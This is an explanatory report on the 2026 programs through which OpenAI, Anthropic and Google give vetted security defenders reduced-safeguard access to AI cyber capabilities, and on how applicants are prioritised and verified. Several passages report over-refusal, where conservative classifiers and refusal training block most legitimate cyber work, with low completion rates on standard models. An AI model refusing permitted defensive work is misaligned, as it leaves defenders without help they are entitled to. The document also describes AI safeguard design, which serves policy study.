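# Who counts as a defender: eligibility for privileged access to AI cyber capabilities, and who is excluded

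## What privileged defender access is and which programs grant it

Privileged defender access is earlier or less restricted use of an AI model's cyber capabilities, which a developer gives only to defenders it has approved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all opened such programs in 2026, as their models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An approved security team can have a model write a working attack on the team's own systems to see whether a flaw is serious. The model will usually refuse the same request from a customer without approval. The companies decide whom to approve, sometimes together with the US government, and their decisions affect which hospitals, banks and software projects can find their own weaknesses before someone else does.

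### Why defence and attack need the same skill

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. To repair one, a defender has to find it, show that it is real, and then write and install a patch. Showing that it is real often means writing an exploit, which is code that triggers the flaw on purpose. An attacker finds and tests vulnerabilities in the same way, but then uses the exploit instead of writing a patch.

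In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an affected machine crash it. Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers, who fixed it. An attacker with the same model could have kept the flaw secret and used it to crash firewalls.

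Dual-use cyber work is security work that helps both defenders and attackers. The standard example is writing an exploit to test a flaw, but milder requests are ambiguous too. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer planning to fix them or from someone planning to exploit them. A model cannot reliably determine whose code it is reading.

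Developers therefore put cyber safeguards on the models they sell to everyone. They train the models to refuse some requests and add classifiers, which are separate automatic filters that detect suspicious cyber activity and can stop a response. These safeguards also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic calls its safeguards conservative in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and acknowledges that they block most cyber work on its public models. In an internal OpenAI test reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the restricted-access GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Much of that gap is probably due to permission rather than skill, since OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

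The blocks can seem arbitrary to a working researcher. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on a German-language technical blog, Van de Meer (2026) described being interrupted several times while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system for a non-offensive purpose. The classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5, and an older model answered instead. Something other than the typed question may have triggered the filter, because the classifiers also scan files, search results and whatever else the model reads. Van de Meer still thought the barrier was right and would have been more worried without one.

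A program lifts some of these safeguards for an approved account, but not others. As van de Meer explains, Anthropic sorts blocked requests into two groups. Developing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, which have almost no defensive purpose, stay blocked for everyone. Approval can unlock work with an obvious defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw during an authorised test. At OpenAI, reduced refusals stay off until someone in the approved organisation turns them on, and OpenAI warns that some safeguards still apply afterwards.

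### What a program can give

One benefit is early access to a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally when it gave the model to selected organisations in April. Defenders with early access can search their own code and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a comparable tool. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), written by Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls this period an "adaptation window". In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, so the window would close sometime between December 2026 and June 2027.

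Another form of privileged access is fewer refusals on a model already on sale, a benefit that lasts as long as the safeguards do. Defenders without it can buy the model but cannot use it for the blocked tasks. Early access can also turn into this kind of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 made the Mythos model broadly available with dual-use cyber work blocked. After that, approved teams' advantage over the public was mostly permission to use the model for that work.

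Some programs also subsidise use of their models and provide staff time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, its first access program, and priced Mythos Preview afterwards at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). OpenAI began with $10 million in credits in February and now offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. In October Anthropic (2026) added on-site engineers for organisations that run infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and free regular scans for open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and share.

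Credits and engineers do not count as privileged defender access because they do not by themselves change what a model will do for a user. They can still matter more than access does. By June, Anthropic had concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. An organisation with no security team may gain more from an engineer who writes the patch than from permission to run a model that nobody on its staff knows how to use.

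Some defenders receive a model's results without getting access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns findings and suggested fixes, without the customer prompting the model for the scan. In August, OpenAI made a similar arrangement with security firms and consultancies, which use its cyber models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the approved firm. The reasoning is that someone who receives only a patch has little chance to steer the model towards an attack.

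### The programs

**OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber** came first, as a pilot launched on February 5, 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI widened the program on April 14. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set its scale at thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a public model trained to refuse less security work. Turner's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026) reported the May launch of Daybreak, a wider cyber defence initiative that builds on Trusted Access. Trusted Access has since taken the Daybreak name, and its application form is now titled *Request Daybreak Access*. Since August it has had two access tiers, each with its own permitted work, applicants and conditions: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on one's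 own or a consenting party's systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest restricted model on November 5.

**Anthropic's Project Glasswing** started on April 7 with eleven outside launch partners (including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries. A US export directive interrupted access in June, and late that month Anthropic began restoring it to selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report published in Claims Journal as *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security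 Teams* (2026). Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times larger, because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

Anthropic introduced its **Cyber Verification Program** in April, in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement. The program was meant for security professionals whose work the new safeguards would disrupt. It originally offered one level of reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models and did not include Mythos. On October 6, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing under the Cyber Verification name, creating three tiers that all include Mythos, and moved Glasswing's members to the highest tier.

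**Google's Fairwind Program** opened on September 2 with more than 650 partners worldwide, over three times the number in Glasswing after its June expansion. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only a set of those partners get the restricted Gemini cyber model, so the 650 may include organisations without it, which would make the comparison slightly too favourable to Google. Partners with the model can pair it with CodeMender, a software agent that finds flaws, writes fixes and tests them.

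The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Program | Status | Who may ask | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Active, as Daybreak Access | Individuals (Blue only) and organisations | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus cyber models |
| Project Glasswing | No longer separate; members moved to the Cyber Verification Program | Nobody | Nothing of its own |
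| Cyber Verification Program | Active, with three tiers | Individuals (lowest tier only) and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with safeguards that vary by tier |
| Fairwind Program | Active | Organisations, through Google Cloud | For a set of partners, the Gemini cyber model and CodeMender |

Approval in some tiers gives less access than the labels suggest. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Individual researchers cannot apply for Red, so they must do dual-use work on older models. Anthropic's lowest tier includes the current Mythos 5.2 but limits the kind of work users can do. On November 30, Anthropic opened its program to US public-sector security teams on Amazon's separate cloud for government work, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders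 can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

### From invitation to application

A developer can fill a program by inviting organisations it chooses, or by publishing requirements and letting anyone apply. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners, although open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate scheme. When a model is new, invitation lets a company move within days, start with the software that most other software depends on, and know whom it is dealing with. But the company cannot invite competent defenders it has never heard of, and they have no decision to contest because it never considered them.

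In its April 14 announcement, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI argued against that approach. The company doubted that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective criteria and automated identity checks instead of case-by-case choice. Its practice only partly matched this proposal. Individuals could verify themselves on a web page, but companies had to go through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

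Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards taking applications because too many defenders needed access for either company to select them individually. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By August, enterprises could apply for Daybreak Blue inside OpenAI's own products, and individuals and governments had separate forms, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page. In October, Anthropic published the requirements for each tier, with a target of two days for a decision on the lowest tier and two weeks on the middle one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

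Google has moved the least toward an application process. An organisation that wants Fairwind contacts its Google Cloud account team, and one that is not yet a Google Cloud customer must first become one. This request is somewhat like an application, but the first person to read it works with Google Cloud customers.

Developers still have discretion after publishing their requirements, mostly over access to their strongest models. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier in depth with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. An applicant to its middle tier may fit a listed description and still not be admitted. OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber on top of Daybreak Red, and one factor it weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which no certificate can prove. Access for ordinary defensive work has shifted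 from invitation to application. Organisations can now also apply for the most powerful tools without an invitation, but the developer still chooses which applicants get access.

The operator of such a program first has to decide whom to serve while places and reviewers are scarce, and whether that should depend on an applicant's sector or on the number of people an attack could reach. It then has to decide how to verify that applicants are who they claim to be, can do the work and will keep the access safe. It also needs rules on nationality, ownership and location, and on government agencies, both in the developer's own country and in allied states. These choices have uneven effects on large companies, small organisations, open-source maintainers and defenders in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). Finally, the operator has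 to decide how strict the requirements should be and what legitimate defenders can do if they are wrongly rejected.

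## Deciding whom to serve first: sector and number of people affected

A program has to rank defenders when it cannot admit them all at once. In June, Glasswing had admitted only a tiny fraction of the defenders that Anthropic expected to need such tools. The main obstacle was that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for it to release the model to everyone, and it knew of no other developer that had. It therefore had to trust each organisation it let in, and every admission added employees who might misuse their access or leak it. The order of admission mattered because the adaptation window might already be closing for an organisation that joined six months late.

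Programs mostly decide whom to serve first by sector and reach. They favour sectors that people cannot easily do without, such as power or healthcare. Reach is the number of people a successful attack on an organisation's software or systems could affect. Sector is easier to check, since a water company can prove its sector in minutes, whereas reach has to be estimated, and two people estimating in good faith could differ by a factor of ten. But the same sector can include a national grid operator and a firm that supplies one village, so a program with few places usually needs some measure of size as well.

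### What the sector lists include and omit

Glasswing's first wave concentrated on large technology and finance companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) described the reaction of firms that Anthropic had left out. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as pumping in a water plant. The article relies on four unnamed people, one of whom thought that those who chose the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms". Hackers backed by Iran had already disrupted control systems in several sectors by targeting equipment from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, according to a US government advisory in April.

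The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June filled part of this gap by covering power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries that the first group had barely represented. Nozomi Networks, which specialises in operational technology security, joined in July, as Tarre reported in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (2026).

In October, Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, a separate scheme for operational technology that starts with power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) describes the eleven founding partners, which include Rockwell Automation, as consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. The partners use Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and threat research to find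 and fix flaws in their customers' systems.

A water utility can therefore benefit without holding a place in the program, if it is a customer of one of the partners. The partner probably also chooses which utility to help first. It was unclear at launch who would pay for the computing, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026). If the utilities have to pay, the poorest may wait longest. Anthropic planned to start with "a small cohort of providers" and learn which strategies work, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026).

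Google divides Fairwind's priorities into three groups, which Flynn lists as governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and "core technology platforms", meaning software that very many other products and organisations build on. Only the second group is defined by sector in the usual sense.

| Program | Named priorities | Services missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
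| Project Glasswing, June expansion | Power, water, healthcare, communications, hardware | Transport, food, local government |
| Fairwind Program | Governments; healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance; core technology platforms | Water, transport, food |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Operational technology in power, water and transport | Hospitals, telecommunications, banks, food |

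These lists set priorities and do not formally exclude anyone else. Anthropic introduced its June list with "such as", so the group may have included other industries. Still, none of the three lists clearly covers food distributors, although people depend on food at least as much as on telephones. A railway could fit Anthropic's October program, but Google's does not mention transport. The differences probably come partly from each company's existing customers and what it noticed first, as the complaints about Glasswing suggest.

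### The 100-million estimate

Anthropic described its June partners by reach as well as by industry. Each maintained code whose compromise could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were what Anthropic called vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations use.

The figure describes the organisations that Anthropic chose and is not a published entry requirement. The announcement did not include the calculation or a definition of "affect", so a person whose electricity fails for a week and a person whose email address leaks could both count. The estimates must also overlap heavily, because the same person relies on a phone maker, a bank's software supplier and a power company. If "most" means at least 76 of the 150 new partners, their estimates add up to more than 7.6 billion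 people, close to the world's population. The total therefore does not show how many people the program protects.

A threshold near 100 million people would also favour companies with users in many countries over national utilities. Only about sixteen countries have that many inhabitants. A power company that supplies every household in a country of 40 million would fall short, while a maker of widely used office software could easily qualify. The phrase "most partners" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic may well have made them for utilities, but outsiders cannot tell because the announcement named none of the new members.

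Serving the organisations with the greatest reach first also suits the developer's business. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called Glasswing the company's "most concrete enterprise moat" because it ties major institutions to Anthropic's models and tools. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose partners for commercial reasons. The organisations with the greatest reach are often the most valuable customers, so ranking by reach and ranking by commercial value could produce much the same list. Publishing the selection method would help outsiders see which one Anthropic used.

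### What a place is worth

Reach measures how much damage an attack could do. A program should care about how much damage a place would prevent, and that also depends on what the defender would have found and fixed anyway. A simple formula multiplies four things:

**value of a place = reach × chance of a serious flaw × chance that it would otherwise go unfound × chance of a patch**

Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. "Unfound" means that no defender would discover the flaw in time without the privileged access. The result is a rough estimate of how many people the place can be expected to protect.

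The example below involves a giant firm with a large security team and a smaller supplier that has programmers but no security team. All the figures are invented.

| | Giant firm | Smaller supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100 million | 20 million |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that it would otherwise go unfound | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of a patch | 80% | 60% |
| Value of the place | 3.6 million | 8.64 million |

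Ranking by reach alone would give the place to the giant, although the supplier's place is worth more than twice as much. The giant has five times the reach, but the supplier's three chances multiply to 43.2 percent and the giant's to 3.6 percent, a twelvefold difference. Ranking by reach alone gives the wrong answer whenever the bigger organisation's lead in reach is smaller than the other's lead in the combined chances. If these chances stayed the same but the supplier reached fewer than about 8.3 million people, the place should go to the giant.

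The result also depends on how much a large security team misses. If the giant's team would overlook 12 percent of serious flaws instead of 5, the two places would be worth the same, and above 12 percent the giant should be served first. Early results from Glasswing suggest that large teams miss many flaws. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners, including some of the world's best-staffed technology companies, had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. That total does not separate out the flaws found in well-defended code or those a cheaper tool would have caught.

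In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding software vulnerabilities. If he is right, any organisation able to run another model well could have found many of the same flaws, so it gains less from privileged access. Large companies can do this more easily than suppliers without security staff, which weakens the case for ranking organisations by how many people they reach.

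The last factor, the chance of a patch, can overturn the supplier's advantage. In the example, the supplier's place is worth less than the giant's once that chance drops below 25 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 Glasswing findings that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source maintainers by May 22, of which 97, or about 6 percent, had confirmed patches. At that rate, the supplier's place would be worth 864,000. The comparison is imperfect because many of the reports were only weeks old, and they often went to unpaid maintainers rather than to a company with its own programmers. But an organisation that cannot act on what it finds gains little from a place, however badly it needs help.

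A program can raise a supplier's chance of producing a patch, but it cannot change the supplier's reach. Raising that chance from 6 to 60 percent multiplies the value of the supplier's place by ten, as much as a tenfold increase in reach would. An engineer who writes and tests the fix might achieve that. Operators should therefore decide what support to offer before they rank organisations. An operator that offers only model access should favour organisations with staff to use it, while one that also supplies engineers can choose less capable organisations.

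Nobody can measure these chances precisely before a defender has used the model, but rough categories would still be better than judging by reach alone. Applicants could state on a form whether they employ a security team, when an outsider last tested their code, and how long their last ten serious fixes took. Large firms will probably report faster fixes, while small ones will probably be more likely to lack a security team or a recent outside test. The formula makes this trade-off between need and speed of repair explicit.

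### When one fix protects everyone downstream

The number of people affected makes most sense as a criterion for software vendors. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same record-keeping software. Giving each hospital access would require 2,000 reviews and set 2,000 teams looking for the same flaw, which most of the hospitals could not repair because only the vendor controls the code. If the vendor has access instead, it can write one patch for all of them, including hospitals that have no security staff and never applied.

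Google made this argument for including core technology platforms in Fairwind, and soon had an example. Its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). A rule that admitted only healthcare providers would have excluded the company best placed to fix it. The argument is very strong for software that updates itself, such as a web browser, because most users receive the patch within days without doing anything.

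It gets weaker where customers have to install the patch themselves. Operators of industrial equipment often cannot shut it down for an update, and known flaws can stay unpatched for years, as Constantin notes. For these systems, reach should include only the people whose provider will install the fix. If a vendor's products serve 100 million people but only a fifth of its customers update in time, the useful figure is closer to 20 million. Publishing a patch can make customers who haven't updated less safe for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw.

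Vendor patches can't fix every weakness. A water utility may have connected its pumps to the internet through a badly configured machine, or a city may run a tax system that its own staff wrote twenty years ago. Someone has to examine such systems on site, but each serves too few people to rank highly by number of people affected. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program suits this problem better than Glasswing did, since its partners work on their customers' own installations. Sabin raises a practical difficulty that remains, which is how to test and deploy a fix without interrupting the service.

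Reach also doesn't measure how badly each person is hurt. By reach alone, an attack that stops 5 million people from opening a photo app is a hundred times more important than one that cuts off safe water to a town of 50,000. Few people would agree, and a program could correct for this by multiplying reach by a weight for severity. The two attacks would rank equally if losing safe water counted as a hundred times worse than losing the app. The weight might reasonably be higher still for a town whose only hospital closes. Choosing the weight is a moral judgement, but so is giving every harm the same weight, which is less defensible.

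So far, the developers have helped smaller bodies mostly with money and support. Anthropic set aside $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller one, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. That would cover 150 smaller governments at the maximum grant. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that have given hands-on security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. The $1 billion commitment described in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also covers training and technical support. It focuses on "essential services", which include small-town water companies as well as national ones.

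A program that wants both kinds of benefit could divide its places into two pools. Vendors would compete on reach, adjusted for how many customers install their patches. Operators of local services would compete on the severity of an outage and how few alternatives people would have. In a single pool ranked by reach, a water company that serves 50,000 people would always lose to a software vendor with 100 million users.

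## Verifying applicants: identity, credentials and security controls

A program may prioritize water companies and hospital software vendors, but anyone can apply in a water company's name. The operator has to verify who the applicant is, whether they do real security work, and whether they can prevent others from using their access. Good evidence on one of these points is a poor guide to the others, since a criminal can hold a valid passport and a skilled team of testers can share a single password.

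Developers use different evidence to verify identity, credentials and security controls. They check documents or business records to confirm who an applicant is. Credentials are outside evidence of competence or standing, such as a certification or a published credit for finding a flaw. For security controls, applicants mostly give an attestation, a formal statement that they meet a requirement, which the program may not check.

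### Who the applicant is

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to check applicants. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government ID and a phone camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also needs its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs.

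Registration numbers are often public, so a stranger could copy one. Anthropic also requires an owner or administrator of the organisation's account to submit the application, using the organisation's email domain if it has one. An impostor would also need control of a company mailbox.

A successful identity check connects the account to a person or company that the developer can ban, sue or report to the police, but it does not show what they intend to do. Criminals can borrow or steal documents, and in many countries anyone can register a company for a small fee without doing any business. The person who passed the check may also hand the account to someone else afterwards.

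The checks can also go wrong for honest applicants. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents, wrong registration numbers and technical faults among the causes. OpenAI made a more serious mistake with Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work. After correcting a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and told the users to apply again without promising approval.

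A user in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported that approved access had worked normally until August 19, when it disappeared and OpenAI's site displayed a message that the user's identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". Another user got the same message immediately after passing a Persona check, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. An applicant can't tell from this message whether the problem is a bad photograph or a decision about eligibility, and OpenAI does not let its support staff explain the checks or override the result. These two complaints don't show how often this happens.

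### Whether the applicant does real security work

Every program requests a description of the applicant's work, but this is weak evidence because a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. Credentials are stronger evidence because someone else has already examined the applicant. An exam certificate shows that a person could break into practice systems when they took the exam. An audit shows how an organisation runs its security, and a published vulnerability credit shows that someone found a real flaw.

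Credentials don't prove good intentions. A talented attacker could pass a certification exam and might have an excellent record of finding flaws. Credentials mainly keep out people only pretending to do security work. They also favour applicants with something to lose, since a firm that spent years earning an accreditation would risk losing it by attacking a stranger's network.

Forged documents are another problem. Anthropic reviews applications faster when they link to a source it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's. This catches people who submit a colleague's certificate, but it can cause problems for firms that don't trade under their legal name.

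The lowest tiers require little of this. Anthropic asks individual researchers to verify their identity and describe their work, but it lists no required certificate or published finding. In October, Claims Journal had described that tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". A record probably still helps, but a newcomer without one can apply. That seems reasonable for a tier that excludes the most dangerous work, because a credential requirement would shut out people who need access to earn their first credit for reporting a vulnerability.

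### Whether the applicant can keep the access safe

A thief can still gain access through an honest and capable team's account. Most account theft starts with a stolen password, so programs require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof such as a code from a phone. Attackers can get around the weaker kinds with a fake login page that collects both the password and the code. Phishing-resistant MFA prevents this with, for example, a hardware key that works only with the genuine site.

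Programs that use a model automatically often identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that works like a password. People accidentally leave keys in shared files and public code, and anyone who finds one can use it until it expires. A stolen key that never expires could work for years, but if a company replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for about three and a half days on average.

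Developers can enforce some of these rules in software. On Anthropic's developer console, a workspace (a separate area within a company's account) stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Software cannot verify whether an employer has run background checks on its staff, so Anthropic asks for an attestation instead.

All these controls are much better at keeping outsiders out than at stopping approved employees from misusing the model. Anthropic therefore stores members' data by default to check for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this storage for its strongest models can keep the exemption for internal work, which makes their own supervision of staff more important.

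### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic publishes the most detailed requirements of the three companies. All its tiers include the same models, so a higher tier adds only permission for more dangerous work. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and a red team imitates real attackers to test an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
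|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, exploits, offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
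| Required controls | MFA; API keys replaced at least every seven days; stricter rules from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | All Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

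Outbound network controls restrict which outside systems a computer can contact, so a compromised machine cannot easily send data to an attacker. Single sign-on gives each employee one company login for many services, so when someone leaves, the company can end their access to all those services by closing that login.

The user limits reduce the chance that somebody on an approved team misuses or leaks the access. Suppose each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one incident would be about 2.5 percent for 25 users, 7 percent for 75 and 63 percent for 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer might allow a thousand people to analyse malware and only 25 to attack a simulated power grid.

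Administrators count towards the user limits in Anthropic's console even if they never run a test. A company with 70 testers and eight administrators would have 78 users, three over the Red Team limit, and every workspace would lose its access until the number came down. New users must also belong to the team named in the application, so a company can't get approval for a specialist group and then give the places to its developers.

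Running a power grid does not qualify an operator for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. In the joint review with the US government, an applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test systems such as power grids and list the activities that it cannot perform under Red Team Access. Anthropic explained in October that the Glasswing members who moved into the tier did not need new approval for current models, so their places rest on their earlier selection rather than on the review that new applicants face.

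No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), extortion or physical damage. Even a Specialized team testing a flight system must avoid actions that could harm the aircraft.

### The stricter login rules from December 15

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant MFA and will no longer let members use static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing these keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity with an account it already has, for example at a cloud provider, and receives a temporary credential limited to certain functions. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the method as suitable for anything from a two-person startup to a large enterprise, and stresses that there is no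 permanent Anthropic key to leak.

The change closes a security gap that mattered most in this tier, because Defense Access has no default user limit and a large security department may have hundreds of people whose passwords an attacker could try to steal. The MFA part should be cheap for a small team, which could buy a few hardware keys. Replacing API keys takes more work, because someone has to update every automated tool that still uses one.

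The rule on API keys is more confusing for Red Team applicants. Anthropic lists keys "replaced at least every seven days" among the controls for the two upper tiers, but its setup instructions for the developer console require Red Team customers to turn API keys off. A team can satisfy both versions by preparing to work without keys. If it builds a weekly replacement system instead, it may discover after approval that its workspace won't activate.

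### Proofs for Red Team Access

Red Team applicants need evidence of their work as well as the controls in the table. Anthropic sets different requirements for in-house teams, established testing firms and smaller testing firms. Government red teams have their own list, which is very similar to the one for in-house teams.

An in-house team has to supply all of the following:

- proof that its organisation runs a security program, such as an audit certificate or a long-running bug bounty
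- the team's name, its lead and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of the team's ability, which can be members' certifications, public research or talks, or an internal test report with the confidential parts removed

Operators of critical infrastructure also submit their listing in a sector registry. They may cite a security obligation that applies to their sector as proof that they have a security program.

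A testing firm needs only one accepted proof in its own name, which can be full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), status as a CVE Numbering Authority, a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number.

The table below explains what each proof can and cannot establish.

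| Proof | Accepted from | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | In-house teams | An outside auditor found an organised system for managing security risks | Whether the audit covered the part of the organisation where the team works |
| SOC 2 Type II report | In-house teams | An auditor examined whether security controls worked over a period, not just on one day | The skill of the testers |
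| Paid bug bounty, at least 12 months old | In-house teams | The organisation has offered outsiders money for reporting flaws for a year or more | How quickly it fixes them |
| Cybersecurity section of the annual report | In-house teams | The company has publicly described how it manages cyber risk | Whether its own description is accurate |
| OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester certification | In-house teams and smaller firms | A named person passed an exam in penetration testing | The person's honesty and recent experience |
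| Full FIRST membership | Testing firms | An international association of incident response teams has admitted the firm | Skill at attack, because FIRST is about responding to incidents |
| CVE Numbering Authority listing | Testing firms | The firm may assign catalogue numbers to flaws within an agreed area | Whether it tests other people's systems |
| Recent CVE credit | Testing firms | A published record names the firm as a flaw's finder | How difficult or serious the flaw was |
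| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | Testing firms | An outside scheme has approved the firm's testing or assessment work | How carefully it will supervise an AI model |

CREST is an international accreditation body for security testing. CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test public-sector and critical systems, and FedRAMP 3PAO status lets a firm assess cloud services for US federal agencies. These three accreditations are the closest match to the permitted work, because their holders test or assess other organisations' systems. FIRST membership and CVE numbering authority status are better evidence that a firm is established and knows how to handle sensitive reports, but a software company could have both without ever doing a penetration test for a client.

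A smaller firm without any of those proofs instead needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the previous 12 months.

The smaller-firm route rightly tests whether a firm has recently done the work for a paying client. But one recent CVE credit replaces all four requirements, including the minimum age, and Anthropic does not define "recent" or set a minimum severity. A month-old company that reported one trivial flaw would match the published list, while a company with eleven months of successful client work and no CVE credit would not.

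AI is also making CVE credits weaker evidence of expertise. Anthropic's scanning of open-source code found 5,500 vulnerabilities between April and October, Claims Journal reported. Its public models can search a user's own source code for flaws without special approval. A firm with little expertise could plausibly use one to find a minor bug in somebody else's project and get the credit. Anthropic could tighten the rule by requiring several credits over a year or one for a serious flaw. Until it does, its reviewers have to spot the weak cases themselves.

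### OpenAI's keys, forms and contract

OpenAI sets strict login requirements for individuals but lists no professional credential they must hold. Applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass identity verification and register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical key that meets FIDO2, a technical standard for secure logins. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to comply.

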